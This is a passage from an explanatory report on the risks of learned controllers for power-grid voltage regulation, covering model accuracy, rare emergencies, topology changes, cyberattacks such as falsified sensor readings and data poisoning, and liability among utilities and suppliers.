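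Stewart and colleagues note that training a controller safely in simulation depends on good grid models, and that getting such models is still a challenge. Bui and colleagues write that accurate modelling has become nearly impossible in some cases, particularly for large networks. Stability proofs and safety filters also depend on good grid models.

**Rare events.** RAND warns that AI could make erratic decisions in a natural disaster or another emergency with few examples in its training data. Operators have few real blackouts to train a controller on, and simulated ones are only as accurate as the simulator. An engineer could see what a readable controller would do in such an emergency, but would still have to know which action is right.

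Su and colleagues list changes in the grid's layout among the main unsolved problems for safe learning. When an operator opens a line, each inverter's effect on the voltage can change within seconds, and a gain that was stable may no longer be, even if its value is known. A controller that learns online might adapt, but the voltage could leave its band before the controller has collected enough data.

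**Cyberattack.** Stewart and colleagues identify deliberately misleading inputs as a danger to learned controllers. Conventional controllers are vulnerable too. If an attacker freezes the voltage reading at 4 per cent too high, droop control with a gain of 3 lowers the real voltage by 6 per cent of nominal at every step. A neural network may have a further weakness, since Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis found that even a tiny change in its inputs can alter its output. An attacker who can alter an online learner's training data could also change how it behaves after the attack ends.

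**Liability.** A utility may buy a controller from a supplier that uses another company's model and updates it. Stewart and colleagues write that AI creates new boundaries of shared risk among utilities, suppliers, developers and regulators, and that some suppliers may not exist for long. If an update causes a blackout, a readable network could help investigators find the fault, but the contract and the law would still determine who pays. If the supplier has closed, the utility may have nobody who can correct the model.
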